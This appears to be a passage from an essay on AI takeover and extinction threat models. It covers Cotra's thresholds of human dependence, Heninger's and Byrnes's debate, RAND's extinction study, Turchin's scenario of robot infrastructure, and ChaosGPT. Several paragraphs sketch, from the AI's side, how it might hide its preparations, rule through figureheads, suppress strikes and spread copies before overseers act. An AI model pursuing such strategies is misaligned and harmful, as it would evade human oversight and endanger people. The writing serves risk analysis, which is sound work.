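Skill matters as well. If one of the 3,000 had to know how to polish mirrors for EUV scanners, the AI would need to win over someone from a very small group, and it could not easily replace a person who refused. If the AI had all the expertise and needed people only for manual work, it could use almost anyone.

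A head count also doesn't show how much the AI would lose without those people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring dependence by how far output would fall if people stopped working. So far, the fall would have been 100% in every major industry. Farmers have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but their tractors still wouldn't run without people.

Cotra names three points on the way to independence. At "adequacy", machines can produce something by themselves, though far less than with human help. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because feeding and working with them would use more resources than they contributed. Chess reached supremacy some time ago, since a human partner no longer helps a computer to win. She expects AI research to pass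 all three points earlier than the production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on.

An AI population that had only just reached adequacy in production could perhaps survive the loss of all humans, but it would lose most of its output. It would therefore have a practical reason to keep people alive even after it could survive without them. That reason would weaken as the machines improved and disappear at supremacy.

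### Would killing everyone be suicide?

An AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself without people would lose everything. Jeffrey Heninger makes this argument in the AI Impacts essay on whether an AI could outlive humanity, pointing out that both sides can lose a conflict. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

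Heninger thinks an AI that practised the necessary skills first would be easier to detect. It could instead try to enslave or persuade the people who already have those skills. He thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all of the relevant people, who live in many countries and probably hold many different political beliefs, whereas an ordinary conspirator can pick whoever is easiest to persuade. This objection is strong if the AI needs tens of millions of people but much weaker if it needs a few thousand.

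Byrnes, who described how an AI might live on scavenged hardware, complained that the AI Impacts essay never looks at these problems from the AI's side. He agrees that an AI would need people for some time and thinks the interesting question is how long. He suggests imagining a person with as much influence as an AI might have in a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without humans. This suggests that an AI could reduce its dependence on people in many small steps, most of which would look like ordinary business. It might then avoid the choice Heninger describes, between killing everyone before it is prepared and openly rehearsing how to run the whole economy.

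It might also be hard to tell when the AI no longer needed anyone. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. The AI might be equally unsure, and a cautious one might then wait longer than it needed to. Cotra still thinks it is useful to ask how a hostile AI would become self-sufficient, because this helps people know what to watch for.

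Readers raised further objections to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay (TAI stands for transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably also foresee its need for power stations and secure its independence first. If so, Heninger's argument bears only on when such an AI would attack, not whether it would. Another expected that an ambitious AI could become self-sufficient fastest, and with the fewest resources, by keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

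### What extinction would take

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, and they tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

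The RAND team concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet could in principle kill everyone, but only through a sustained effort that could not happen by accident. According to The Sociable, RAND's full report, published in May 2025, found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could do considerable damage.

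According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and to control physical systems that could cause it. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would need to keep operating without human support, because some people would still be alive after society began to collapse.

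This last requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. The AI would have to keep running only until the last survivors were dead. That might take years, but the AI would not need to multiply or make new chips. A good stock of processors and solar panels might last that long. Keeping enough machines working all over the world to reach people in hiding would be harder.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, replied that RAND had used the wrong standard. It saw no reason why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had thought of. It also argued that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that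 gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's result as reassuring about AI in general. But the example omits that Germany had already invaded with an army that could occupy the country. An AI would need either human soldiers and police who obeyed it or robots that could replace them. Many human rulers have found soldiers and police who would obey them.

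In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues that an AI which wants to rule a world without people needs infrastructure that works without them. Nanotechnology would suit the AI best, because it might be quick to build and easy to hide. But Turchin also describes a route to extinction in a world where nanotechnology does not work and no AI is vastly more intelligent than humans. An AI first gains power in one country, ruling through human figureheads. It then has robots build more robots until they can replace the population, and only then attacks everyone else.

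Turchin guesses that building the robots might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That seems much too short. TSMC needed over three years to build a single chip factory in Arizona, even with all its usual suppliers, and in Binder's model a fully automated economy takes about four years to double for the first time. Turchin also says that the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. Rival AIs might use the delay to take over other countries.

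Even so, his scenario answers people who dismiss the danger only because they don't believe in nanotechnology. Outsiders would have years to notice what was happening, but by then the AI would already be running a country, possibly one with nuclear weapons, so stopping it might be much harder than detecting it.

### Control without independence

In the second step of Turchin's scenario, the AI rules a country while it still depends on the people who live there. He also says an AI could dominate the whole world without any robots by enslaving humans, which fits Cotra's view that an AI could take over before it is self-sufficient.

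Depending on people has often failed to restrain dictators. They rely on their subjects to grow food and repair power stations, and those subjects could bring them down by all stopping work on the same day. This seldom happens, because anyone who stops alone is punished and nobody knows how many others would join in. An AI that directed workers through cameras and earpieces would be better placed than most dictators to notice a strike being planned.

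An AI would be more vulnerable than a dictator in other ways. Turchin notes that, unlike humans, it needs a constant supply of electricity, and that people could bomb its data centres or cut off their power if it ran in only a few. A few engineers in the right places might be able to do what would otherwise take a general strike. But they would have to act before the AI had copies and power supplies elsewhere, and they would have to know that there was something to resist. Most of the people an AI relied on might not know, since neither an engineer at a power company nor someone who sells pumps can tell what a data centre is computing.

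People would also come to depend on the AI. If it ran hospitals, food deliveries and banks, they could not switch it off without hurting themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could then take over the world very easily if they wanted to.

Until then, an AI that needed millions of workers would have a reason to keep them alive and healthy, and to preserve much of the society around them. It would have no such reason to let them choose their government, or to look after people whose work it did not need. Dependence on people therefore protects much better against extinction than against takeover, and it protects fewer people as the AI needs fewer workers.

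### An AI that does not care whether it survives

Even the protection against extinction assumes that the AI wants to keep running. In the AI Impacts essay, Heninger answers that an AI with long-term goals would care about its survival because it would have to be there to pursue them. Without such goals, it would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. This argument is plausible for an AI that kills people because they are in its way, but it does not apply to an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself, or one whose goal would stay achieved after it had shut down. Heninger accepts that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

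A person could also give an AI such a goal. In 2023 somebody set up ChaosGPT, a program built on a language model, and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing. A more capable successor would still face the practical obstacles RAND described, including the need to keep running until it had finished, but it would not hold back out of concern for its own future.

An AI might also want to survive but misjudge what that requires. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined a successor to ChaosGPT that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It gains control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with dire results for humanity. When it later needs maintenance, it can't reach the right people because the phones no longer work and nobody is there to answer. The reader compared this to a nuclear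 meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and thought it might happen sooner than other disasters because the AI would not need to be clever enough to look after itself.
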